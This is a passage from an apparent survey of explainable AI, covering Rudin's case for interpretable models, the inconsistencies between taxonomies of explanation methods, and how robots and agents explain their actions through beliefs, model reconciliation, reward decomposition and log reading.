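By "explanation" Rudin mostly means a surrogate. Her main example of a misleading surrogate concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, without using race itself. A surrogate can reproduce nearly every score while relying on variables that the original never uses. Guidotti and colleagues' measure of fidelity would not reveal this, because it only counts matching outputs.

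This is a good argument against treating a surrogate's reasons as the model's, but a weaker one against explanations that do not imitate the model. If the bank tells an applicant that debts of €6,000 would have brought the score above 0.80, anyone with access to the model can enter that figure and check. The statement is true but leaves out almost everything about the model. So an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, which the second premise does not account for. Speith adds that the problem mostly affects model-agnostic methods. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, though they too vary in how well they represent it.

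Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they make no sense. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. She also thinks counterfactuals are not enough, partly because they don't help a judge or loan officer take account of facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

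#### Is a readable model as accurate?

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of records. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

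CORELS searches for the rule list *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f\text{ misclassifies case }i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The sum divided by *n* is the share of the *n* training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches can take impractically long, but CORELS eliminates most candidates mathematically and finished the Broward County problem in under a minute. Older programs that add conditions one at a time may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

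Rudin's most persuasive case is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

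Rudin explains these results with what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about as well as the best one. Because real data are limited, this set is often large and varied, so it probably contains at least one simple model. The argument suggests that a readable model is likely to exist but doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem, and Rudin admits that such models may be hard to find. The recidivism example may also have a simpler explanation. If such records contain little information about who will be arrested again, a complex model can't use them to predict much better than a simple one.

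One objection is that images and language do not come as meaningful features. Lipton reports a study of clinical records in which linear models came close to a neural network only when they used heavily engineered features, and those features made the models less decomposable. He also warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that could match people at complex tasks. A hospital that insisted on transparency to win doctors' trust might provide worse care.

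For images, Rudin responds with a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples from that species. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. She says these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are built from. But the similarity scores still come from a deep network, so a user can learn that it matched two throats without learning whether it compared their colour, outline or texture. Rudin's technical proposals cover rule lists, point-based scores and images, and she gives no comparable example for language.

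#### Secrecy and partial purposes

Some black boxes are simple models that a company keeps secret. Rudin infers from COMPAS's documentation that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. Choosing an interpretable type of model does not help in such cases unless someone also forces the company to disclose it. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that applying the stronger rule too broadly could keep companies out of areas where machine learning would be useful.

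Companies also defend secrecy as a way to stop people from gaming the system. Rudin answers that in a well-designed system, people raise their scores by improving what the scores measure. Lipton's account of credit scoring suggests that this is hard to achieve. FICO chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable, and borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't improve their ability to repay.

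The remaining objection is that an explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works. A doctor might benefit from seeing past patients whom a diagnostic model treats as similar, and LIME helped reveal a classifier's dependence on the word "Posting". Rudin partly accepts this. In one study, a neural network for X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault. She would prefer to call the output of many such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends". An engineer could still use output labelled this way to find faults, and a court would be less likely to mistake it for the reason behind a decision.

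Rudin's conclusion is therefore strongest for tables of meaningful features. If a readable model is as accurate as a black box on such data, there is little reason to use the black box, whatever one thinks of post-hoc explanations. If the readable model is less accurate, her argument does not settle the choice, which depends on whether its extra errors would do more harm than errors that nobody can trace.

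### Explanations that fit the categories badly

#### Averaged attributions

Shapley values explain one output at a time, but analysts often average their sizes over many cases to rank the features for the model as a whole. The loan model that the previous section used for Shapley values shows a difficulty with this. Its values for the four kinds of applicant are:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Value for income | Value for debts |
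|---|---|---|---|
| High income, large debts | 10% | +0.300 | 0 |
| High income, small debts | 10% | +0.100 | 0 |
| Low income, large debts | 40% | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| Low income, small debts | 40% | −0.025 | +0.125 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | 0.080 | 0.100 |

Debts come first in the ranking even though their value is zero for everyone with a high income. If the analyst averages the same values over high earners only, income gets 0.20 and debts get 0. So the ranking depends on the mix of applicants as well as on the model.

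Under most taxonomies, this ranking would have to be either local or global. It is made of local explanations and describes many cases, but nobody could use it to predict a decision. Speith mentions two categories that fit better: Sokol and Flach's "cohort", for explanations of a group of cases, and Samek and Müller's "meta-explanation", for explanations built out of other explanations.

#### Attention weights

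Many neural networks calculate attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to an intermediate result. A picture of these weights looks like a heat map from a post-hoc method. But the weights are part of the model's own calculation, so they don't require a separate procedure.

*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) calls a method intrinsic if the explanation and the model's parameters develop together during training. Attention weights are therefore intrinsic, since the network learns to produce them during training, but this does not make the network readable. A weight of 0.7 on a word means that 70% of the information about that word went into a mixture, and later layers may ignore that information. The nearly identical pictures for "husky" and "transverse flute" were attention maps. Checking whether a network relied on the parts with high weights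 requires a separate test of faithfulness.

#### Concepts

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to a network's prediction of a class. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", an engineer runs striped and random pictures through the network and finds the direction in one layer's activity that leads from the random pictures to the striped ones. The engineer then checks how often a small step in that direction raises the "zebra" score.

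The result resembles a feature attribution, but "striped" is not one of the network's inputs, which are pixels. The result is also hard to classify by scope, because it covers all zebras but not the whole model. Other researchers build concepts into the network, which first estimates properties such as "striped" or "hoofed" and then uses those estimates to choose a label. A person can read the second step but not the first, so the model is partly readable and partly a black box.

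### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss taxonomies, and found four approaches to constructing them. He did not search systematically, so the sample cannot show how common each approach is, but it does show how much they differ.

Samek and Müller (2019) sort methods mainly by how they work, for example by changing the input slightly or by using the model's internal structure. McDermid and colleagues (2021) sort mainly by what a method produces, such as feature scores, a surrogate model or examples. A third approach, which Speith calls conceptual, describes each method on several dimensions, such as scope and the access it needs. A fourth approach mixes these three. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and Angelov and colleagues (2021) first separate readable models from post-hoc explanations, then list "simplification",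 "feature relevance", "visual" and "local" together as if they were alternatives.

Speith considers the mixed approach best for newcomers because papers that use it cover so many methods. But he also calls its layout highly misleading, partly because the lower categories overlap. Some mixed taxonomies allow only model-agnostic methods to be local or visual. He sees no basis for this restriction, and Grad-CAM is a counterexample because it is model-specific, local and visual.

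The same method often gets different labels:

| Method | Labels in different taxonomies |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Local explanation (Belle and Papantonis), example-based (McDermid and colleagues) |
| LIME | Surrogate model (Angelov and colleagues), simplification (Belle and Papantonis), feature importance (McDermid and colleagues) |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based (McDermid and colleagues), local perturbation (Samek and Müller) |
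| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based (McDermid and colleagues), use of internal structure (Samek and Müller) |
| TCAV | Concept model (Angelov and colleagues), meta-explanation (Samek and Müller) |

The different labels for LIME are compatible, because LIME fits a surrogate and reads feature scores from it, and "simplification" is another name for using a surrogate. The labels for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both attribution methods for neural networks, are harder to reconcile. The two taxonomies use roughly the same distinction but disagree about which side these methods belong on, so they cannot both be right unless they define the distinction differently.

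Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that adds three separate dimensions to the usual ones: how a method works, what it produces and how it presents the result. A method can have more than one label on a dimension. This solves the problem with LIME, but some classifications still depend on judgement. For instance, he puts counterfactuals under feature relevance, which differs from both classifications in the table. This is debatable because, as Wachter and colleagues pointed out, a fact can matter to a decision even if the nearest counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

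He also recommends a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. The database may be more useful, since anyone could sort it by the property they care about.

### Two attempts to cover the whole field

Schwalbe and Finzel built their taxonomy from existing ones. They searched for surveys from 2010 to 2021 in two rounds, one for taxonomies and one for general surveys of explainable AI. They then collected the surveys' terms, merged synonyms and arranged the result to follow the steps of building an explanation system.

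They begin with the problem, which consists of the task and the explanandum (what is to be explained), including how interpretable the model already is. The task matters because many methods work only for certain kinds of output. RISE, for example, explains an image classifier by dimming random patches of a photograph and recording how the score for a class changes. A single score doesn't capture the output of a detector that also draws boxes around objects, so a later version, D-RISE, measures changes in the whole prediction for each object.

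The next part of Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme covers the explanator, their term for the component that produces the explanation. They describe it by its input, its output, how far the user can interact with it and any formal constraints on it. The last part covers metrics, which they divide into those that need no human judgement, those that need human judgement and those that need the complete system in use. Few earlier schemes included evaluation in the same structure. To test their categories, they applied the main ones to more than 50 methods.

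They call the taxonomy complete with respect to the literature they found. Merging was worthwhile because each of the five most detailed earlier collections had properties that the other four lacked. But their search could only find work that used the field's vocabulary. Rudin had said before their survey that reviews of interpretability miss most of the relevant research because its authors often don't use the word "interpretability". A statistician who builds a readable model of patients' recovery after surgery may call it a recovery curve. This gap probably affects interpretable models more than post-hoc methods, whose authors usually present them as explanations.

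*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) is an earlier systematic review that combines a study of surveys with reviews of theories, methods and ways to evaluate them. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, it goes further back than their own review and covers more general topics, but its taxonomy is shallow. Some of the surveys it includes are short or specialised and propose no structured categories.

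Vilone and Longo developed one part of the structure further in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021). They sort explanations into numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed, because the format affects who can use them. They think numbers suit experts better than lay people. Speith's comparison shows that the format reveals little about the content. SHAP is numerical in this scheme and integrated gradients is visual, although both divide an output among the input features. SHAP scores could also be displayed as a chart.

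### Starting from the person's question

Other researchers start from the person who receives the explanation. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and grouped users' needs for explanation by the questions they ask, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". This changes which methods belong together. LIME and Grad-CAM, for example, can both help someone who asks why one photograph received its label. For the refused applicant, "why" leads to a list of feature scores and "why not" to a counterfactual. An engineer who asks how the model works in general needs a global explanation.

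Langer and colleagues (2021) start from what people in different roles need from an explanation. People affected by a decision usually care about local explanations, because they want to know whether the system treated them unfairly. Regulators want to prevent unfairness in general, so local explanations are probably less useful to them. Developers may prefer model-specific methods, which let them examine the model's internals.

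Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) combine types of user with stages of work in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. They distinguish data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, and list 112 questions these users might ask. Only one earlier survey in their comparison listed questions, and by their count it had 20. The questions cover the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality and the way the system communicates. Most explanation methods deal only with the output. For example, LIME or a heat map would not answer a road-safety manager's question about whether the data are reliable in all conditions.

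Schemes like these are useful for finding needs that no method meets, but which needs they reveal depends on the people their authors considered. The three groups in the last example differ in how much they know about AI, but all of them build or use the system, so the scheme leaves out an applicant who has only received its refusal letter.

### Could one taxonomy serve every purpose?

*A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (2023) offers a framework for judging explainable AI methods for all types of users. Its definition of explainable AI requires that relevant users understand and trust the system. But trust is not a suitable goal for every user. An auditor who uses an explanation to discover that a model discriminates understands the model better and should trust it less.

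*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a general scheme could also recommend methods. Researchers disagree about what to explain, to whom, how and why, and different answers to what, to whom and why call for different methods. The best method therefore depends on the purpose, and so does the best first division between methods. A programmer may want to divide them by how they work, a bank by whether they need access to the model, and an applicant by whether they show what to change.

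A shared vocabulary is more realistic. A database could record each method's properties, allow several labels where they apply, and let users sort by the properties that matter to them. But people new to the field can't take in everything at once. Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions for describing a method, and Speith objects that a taxonomy this long no longer gives an overview. Some entries would also need to name a person or a purpose. For example, whether a decision tree is simulatable depends on who is reading it.

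## How agents and robots explain their actions

A robot carrying a parcel across an office building takes the longer of two corridors to the right desk, and the employee who sent the parcel asks why. As with the bank's refusal, someone wants an explanation of one decision, but here the decision is about an action. The action is part of a sequence and serves a goal, and the robot may still change course.

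Research on such questions is called explainable agency or goal-driven explainable AI. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) describe its aim as building agents and robots that can justify their behaviour to a lay user. Data-driven explainable AI, which includes LIME and the other methods described so far, explains how an input led to a model's output. An explanation of why the robot turned also depends on its goal, what it had already done and what it predicted would happen next.

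Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, distinguish the two kinds more sharply and claim that data-driven explanations are useful only for debugging. This is too strong, since a loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual what to change. One robot can also need both kinds of explanation. If the robot avoids the short corridor because an image classifier detected a crowd there, the choice of route needs a goal-driven explanation and the classifier's output needs a data-driven one.

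### Reasons in terms of beliefs and goals

People usually explain each other's actions by citing beliefs, desires and intentions, which psychologists call folk psychology. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window. People could explain this by citing his belief that someone was outside or his goal of seeing who was there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. This can work well even if the person making the prediction knows nothing about the system's internals.

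Sakai and Nagai also use Dennett's distinction between "why" meaning "how come?" and "why" meaning "what for?". In their example, a user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The answer to "how come?" is that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning. The answer to "what for?" is that the user will then have a cold drink to take along later. For the parcel robot, the two answers might be that the short corridor is crowded and that the robot is trying to arrive without hitting anyone.

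Whether a robot's explanation of its action is true depends on how the robot works. Some robots store beliefs and goals as explicit data and consult them to choose actions, so the robot can report that data in its explanation. A robot controlled by a neural network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to "trying to avoid the crowd", even though that explanation would sound just as natural. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies on how people and robots attribute mental states to each other. All eight tested people's reactions, but none examined whether what people were told matched the robot's internal reasoning. The sample is small, and this test does not fit every study equally well, because at least one examined how people interpret robots that have no explanation mechanism.

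### Behaviour that needs less explanation

A robot can sometimes make its intentions clear just by how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion, which matches what people expect when they already know the goal, from legible motion, which lets people who do not know the goal quickly work it out.

Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient motion. If *C*(ξ) is the cost of a path ξ, such as its length, the most predictable path to a known goal is therefore the cheapest one:

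$$\xi_{\text{pred}}=\arg\min_{\xi}C(\xi)$$

For legibility, the observer reasons in the opposite direction, from the part of the path completed so far to the goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the score as

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here *G\** is the true goal, *T* is the duration of the motion, and *P* is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal after seeing the path up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the beginning, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. The probability comes from comparing costs, in a formula that *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) also uses:

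$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})\propto\frac{\exp\bigl(-C(\xi_{S\to Q})-C^*(Q,G)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-C^*(S,G)\bigr)}$$

*S* is the starting point, *Q* is the robot's current position and *C\** is the lowest cost of moving between two points. A goal is likely if the robot's path to *Q*, continued efficiently to that goal, is only a small detour.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups. The cups stand 20 cm apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 cm back, facing the gap between them. A straight path to the cup is 41 cm long. With distances measured in units of 10 cm, the formula gives the right-hand cup a 61% probability of being the target when the hand is halfway along this path. If the hand instead swings out to a point 20 cm forward and 15 cm to the right, the probability there is 76%. This path is more legible but less predictable, because it is 46 cm long and so longer than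 necessary. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

Exaggerating the motion further would score even higher, because the formula includes no goals other than the two cups. Swinging 40 cm to the right gives 86%, on a path about twice as long as the straight one. A real observer might start to wonder whether the robot was reaching for a cup at all. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Motion adjusted within this limit made the goal significantly clearer to novice users, but they found motion beyond it confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

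Researchers have since applied the idea to robots that have no goal of their own. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot assists a person whose goal it must infer. The robot shows which goal it has inferred by how it moves, and how certain that inference is by how much control it takes.

A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer expects, given their understanding of the robot and its task. The parcel robot could be explicable by taking the short corridor, as the employee expected. If it estimates 85 seconds for the short route and 80 for the long one, this would add five seconds to the trip. Sakai and Nagai describe a trade-off between adjusting a plan to match expectations and explaining the better plan. A team may have no time for explanations in a disaster, but a robot at home usually has time to give them.

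The terms are not standard. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), researchers have used "explicability", "predictability" and "transparency" for legibility and similar problems. In the planning literature, which deals more with sequences of actions than with paths through space, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) connects "legible" with revealing the goal and "predictable" with revealing the plan. None of these properties is an explanation in the usual sense. For example, a robot's legible reach shows which cup it will take, but not why.

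### Generation, communication and reception

Researchers often divide explanation into three phases: the robot generates the content, the robot communicates it, and the person receives it and may change their mind. Sakai and Nagai's formal definition covers the last two phases with one function that encodes the content into words or images and another that represents how the person decodes it. An explanation can therefore fail even if the robot generates the right content.

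Han and Norton (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, give the example of a robot that fails to pick up an object because its software found no valid inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that would put the hand in the right place. An expert should be told exactly that, while a bystander should get a simpler description of the same cause, namely that the robot could not reach the object.

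Sado and colleagues list visual, verbal, gestural, numerical and textual ways to communicate an explanation. A parcel robot taking a longer route could say that the short corridor is crowded, or project its planned route onto the floor. A busy passer-by would understand the projection faster, but it would show only where the robot is going, not why.

Much less research concerns reception. Sakai and Nagai found almost no work on what tone or style a robot should answer in, although these affect whether people believe the robot. They mention one method, by Yeung and colleagues, that learns from experience which presentation a user understands best. Most of the methods below concern only generation.

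### Four ways to generate an explanation

#### Citing a belief or a goal

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans that the agent has committed to. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, write each plan in the agent's library as

$$\pi=(\tau,\gamma,\beta)$$

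where τ is the event that triggers the plan, γ is the condition under which it applies and β is the list of steps. One plan for the parcel robot might have a new delivery as its trigger and "the short corridor is crowded" as its condition, with turning into the long corridor as its first step. When a delivery arrives, the robot looks for a plan with that trigger whose condition follows from its current beliefs.

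The explanation comes from the same data. The software finds the plan that contains the action and reports that plan's condition (the short corridor is crowded) or its goal (to deliver the parcel). A step can be a smaller plan, so the software can also report conditions from the larger plans that contain it. Sado and colleagues describe work by Harbers and colleagues, who store the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions in a log and select from it when someone asks for an explanation.

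These explanations are faithful in that the robot did use the quoted condition to choose its plan. Like MYCIN's printed rules, though, they don't explain why the condition matters. The plan does not contain the reason a crowd should make the robot change corridors, which only the programmer knew.

Debrief, a system that Johnson developed for simulated pilots, recalls the situation in which the agent made a decision, changes details of it and runs the decision again. If the decision changes, the altered detail was critical. This avoids storing a full record of the rules that fired. For the parcel robot, one would remove the crowd from the simulation and check whether the robot then took the short corridor. The method resembles counterfactual methods for classifiers but requires a simulation of the agent.

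#### Correcting the person's model

The employee may be surprised because the robot has information that they lack. In the planning literature, model reconciliation means finding a correction to the person's model of the task that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model as well. Planners usually look for the smallest such correction. If π is the robot's plan, *M_H* the person's model and ε a set of facts from the robot's model, they want

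$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\min_{\varepsilon}|\varepsilon|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi,\,M_H+\varepsilon)=C^*(M_H+\varepsilon)$$

The condition requires the plan's cost in the corrected model to equal the lowest cost of any plan in that model. In the parcel example, the cost is travel time:

| | Robot's model | Employee's model |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, driving | 40 s | 40 s |
| Short corridor, crowd | 35 s | not known |
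| Short corridor, slow door | 10 s | not known |
| Long corridor, driving | 60 s | 60 s |
| Long corridor, fire door | 20 s | not known |
| Total, short corridor | 85 s | 40 s |
| Total, long corridor | 80 s | 60 s |

The smallest correction is to tell the employee about the crowd. This raises the short route to 75 seconds in the employee's model, which makes the robot's 60-second route faster. Mentioning only the slow door would raise the short route to 50 seconds, which is still faster than the robot's route, and mentioning the fire door would make the robot's choice look worse.

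A minimal correction can stop working later. If the employee then notices the fire door, they will expect the long route to take 80 seconds and the short route 75, so the robot's choice will look wrong again. Mentioning the slow door as well as the crowd would have prevented this, because the employee would then expect the short route to take 85 seconds. The robot therefore has to choose between a shorter explanation and one that will still work when the employee learns more.

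Sakai and Nagai define the problem more generally, requiring that a person who has received the correction would arrive at the robot's plan through their own way of planning. Showing the person the plan does not count, because it doesn't explain why the robot chose it. Under this definition, the robot must know the person's model of the situation, their criteria for a good plan and how they plan. Sakai and Nagai found no existing method that estimated a person's internal model well.

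Correcting the facts also won't help if the disagreement is about priorities. The employee may know about the crowd and think the robot should push through it. WHY-Plan, a method by Korpan and Epstein that Sado and colleagues describe, contrasts the robot's objective with the one the person probably has in mind. Its sample answer closely fits the parcel robot: "Although a somewhat shorter route exists, I think mine is a lot less crowded." The employee can then see that the robot gave more weight to avoiding people than to distance.

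#### Breaking down learned values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward they can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. Their policy is to take the action with the highest value. If the parcel robot had learned its routes this way, it could report that the long corridor has a value of 3.7 and the short one 1.0, but the employee would learn little from these numbers.

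Reward decomposition splits the reward into meaningful parts before training. The agent learns a separate value *Q_c* for each part *c* and chooses actions by their sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

For the parcel robot, with invented numbers, the result might be:

| Part of the reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on time | 6.2 | 6.0 | +0.2 |
| Avoiding collisions | −0.5 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
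| Saving battery | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 1.0 | +2.7 |

The long corridor is better for punctuality and collisions but worse for the battery. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such a table to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the advantage in collisions is enough, because 3.5 is greater than the battery disadvantage of 1.0. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a real example, comparing two moves by a game-playing agent. Moving left without firing had an advantage of 0.396 in the reward connected with a gopher and a disadvantage of 0.047 in the reward connected with the ground, so the gopher reward explained the choice.

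Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer reward decomposition to heat maps because the agent uses the separate values to choose its actions. But the table does not show why the robot expects collisions in the short corridor. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) also point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot add the method to a finished robot, because they must split the reward before training.

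A list of an agent's rewards alone would give a misleading picture of what it prefers. Septon and colleagues trained agents to play Pacman, in which an ordinary pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost between 20 and 160. The agent trained on these rewards unchanged concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them. To find out what an agent preferred, the researchers had to watch it play several full games and inspect its values.

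Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time. A policy summary is a global explanation that shows a selection of situations and what the agent does in them. The HIGHLIGHTS method selects situations by their importance:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction, the values of the best and worst actions differ by 2.7. Halfway along an empty corridor, driving on might be worth 3.0 and pausing 2.9, a difference of 0.1. A summary would therefore include the junction and leave out the corridor. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids near-duplicates, so ten visits to the same junction do not fill the summary.

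Septon and colleagues combined reward decomposition with summaries of agents' behavior by showing the reward breakdown for each situation in the summary. In two user studies, participants had to identify the priorities of agents that drove on a simulated highway or played Pacman. Reward decomposition helped more than the summaries, but adding the summaries improved understanding further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

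Milani and colleagues note that summaries built this way show where an agent risks doing very badly but not how its behaviours fit together. Sakai and Nagai point out that the summaries can also miss steps that are essential but not urgent. For example, the robot might need a key card to finish the delivery. If collecting the card a few seconds later is almost as good as collecting it now, the values barely differ and the summary leaves that moment out. Sakai and Nagai developed an alternative that estimates how much each step affects the chance of reaching the goal, but they concede that it needs a lot of computation.

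#### Reading the robot's records

Most robots produce logs of sensor readings, commands and errors, which engineers use to find faults. Turning these logs into explanations is difficult, partly because they are so large. Han and Norton cite the robot HERB, which typically generates 0.1 GB of data per minute, and up to 0.5 GB at busy times. Saving everything soon fills the storage, and if new data then overwrite old data, the record of the decision someone asks about may be lost. Logs are also poorly structured, so a line about a blocked path may have no link to the delivery it affected.

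Hayes and Shah's software answers questions about a robot's behaviour using records of what its controller did in each situation. If a person asks when the robot takes the long corridor, the software matches the question to a template, collects the situations in which the robot did so, and looks for a short combination of properties that covers them, such as "carrying a parcel and crowd ahead". It then builds an answer from the phrases attached to those properties. The answer describes a pattern in the robot's behaviour, not necessarily the mechanism that produced it.

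Robots with a behaviour tree have a more convenient record. A behaviour tree is a diagram of tasks, conditions and fallbacks that a program works through from top to bottom. With such a tree, the parcel robot might try the short corridor and, if that is crowded, take the long one. To explain the turn, software finds the active branch and the condition that failed. It can then put these into a fixed sentence or pass them to a language model for more flexible wording.

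Language models can also read the logs and answer in ordinary sentences. This makes it much easier to answer questions that nobody prepared for, but the model may give a fluent answer that the logs do not support. Earlier systems had a similar problem. Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the game Frogger, then trained a neural network to produce similar remarks about a software player's moves. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationales can increase people's trust without being based on how the agent decided. For example, the parcel robot could say that it turned to avoid a crowd when it actually turned because of a fault in its map.

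### One explainer or several

A robot usually combines several programs, such as one for planning the task, one for navigation and one for speech. The employee doesn't know which of them caused the detour, so will ask a general question. In *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), each part of the robot therefore has its own explainer, and a selector above them decides which one should answer.

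One system for a household robot with five parts has a separate explainer for each part. A language model explains the task plan, and another reads the navigation logs after simple filters have removed irrelevant lines. A fixed sentence is used when speech times out. A causal model produces counterfactuals about the robot's attempts to ask people for help, and LIME identifies the ingredient that most influenced a pizza recommendation. If a part has failed or the plan is invalid, a selector automatically chooses the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

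Love and colleagues compared the design with a single language model that received all the same information, and with a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers. They created 20 situations, mostly failures, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a person who refused to help. They worded each task in three ways and asked three questions about each run, so each method had to produce 180 explanations.

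| | Layered design | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The merged version's explanations usually included the correct cause but often added something false. For instance, when the robot could not move because it was charging, the explanation included that reason but also a nonexistent mistake in the robot's plan. Irrelevant information seems to have done more harm than missing information.

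The test favoured the layered design in some ways. The speech explainer could recognise only one kind of failure, which was the only speech failure in the test. The selector's rule for failures also suited situations in which most things went wrong, and the selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. The single model was competitive on planning and navigation and was weak mainly on requests for human help. All the language models were copies of phi4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger model might have handled the long logs better. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. No users took part, so the results measure accuracy, not whether the explanations helped anyone.

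The selector made one mistake, on a question about why the robot had not gone to the living room. The planner had left out that trip, but the selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which had no information about the missing step. Choosing an explainer can be hard because the wording of a question like this does not show whether the planner or the navigation component was responsible.

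### When to explain and what to include

A robot that explained every action would soon become annoying. Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot that behaves unexpectedly. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to open the dishwasher first, although the table is closer. Participants read up to six such scenarios, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

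Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and a standard logistic regression treats them as independent. Participants also rated six types of explanation for usefulness:

| Content of the explanation | Average rating (1 to 5) |
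|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

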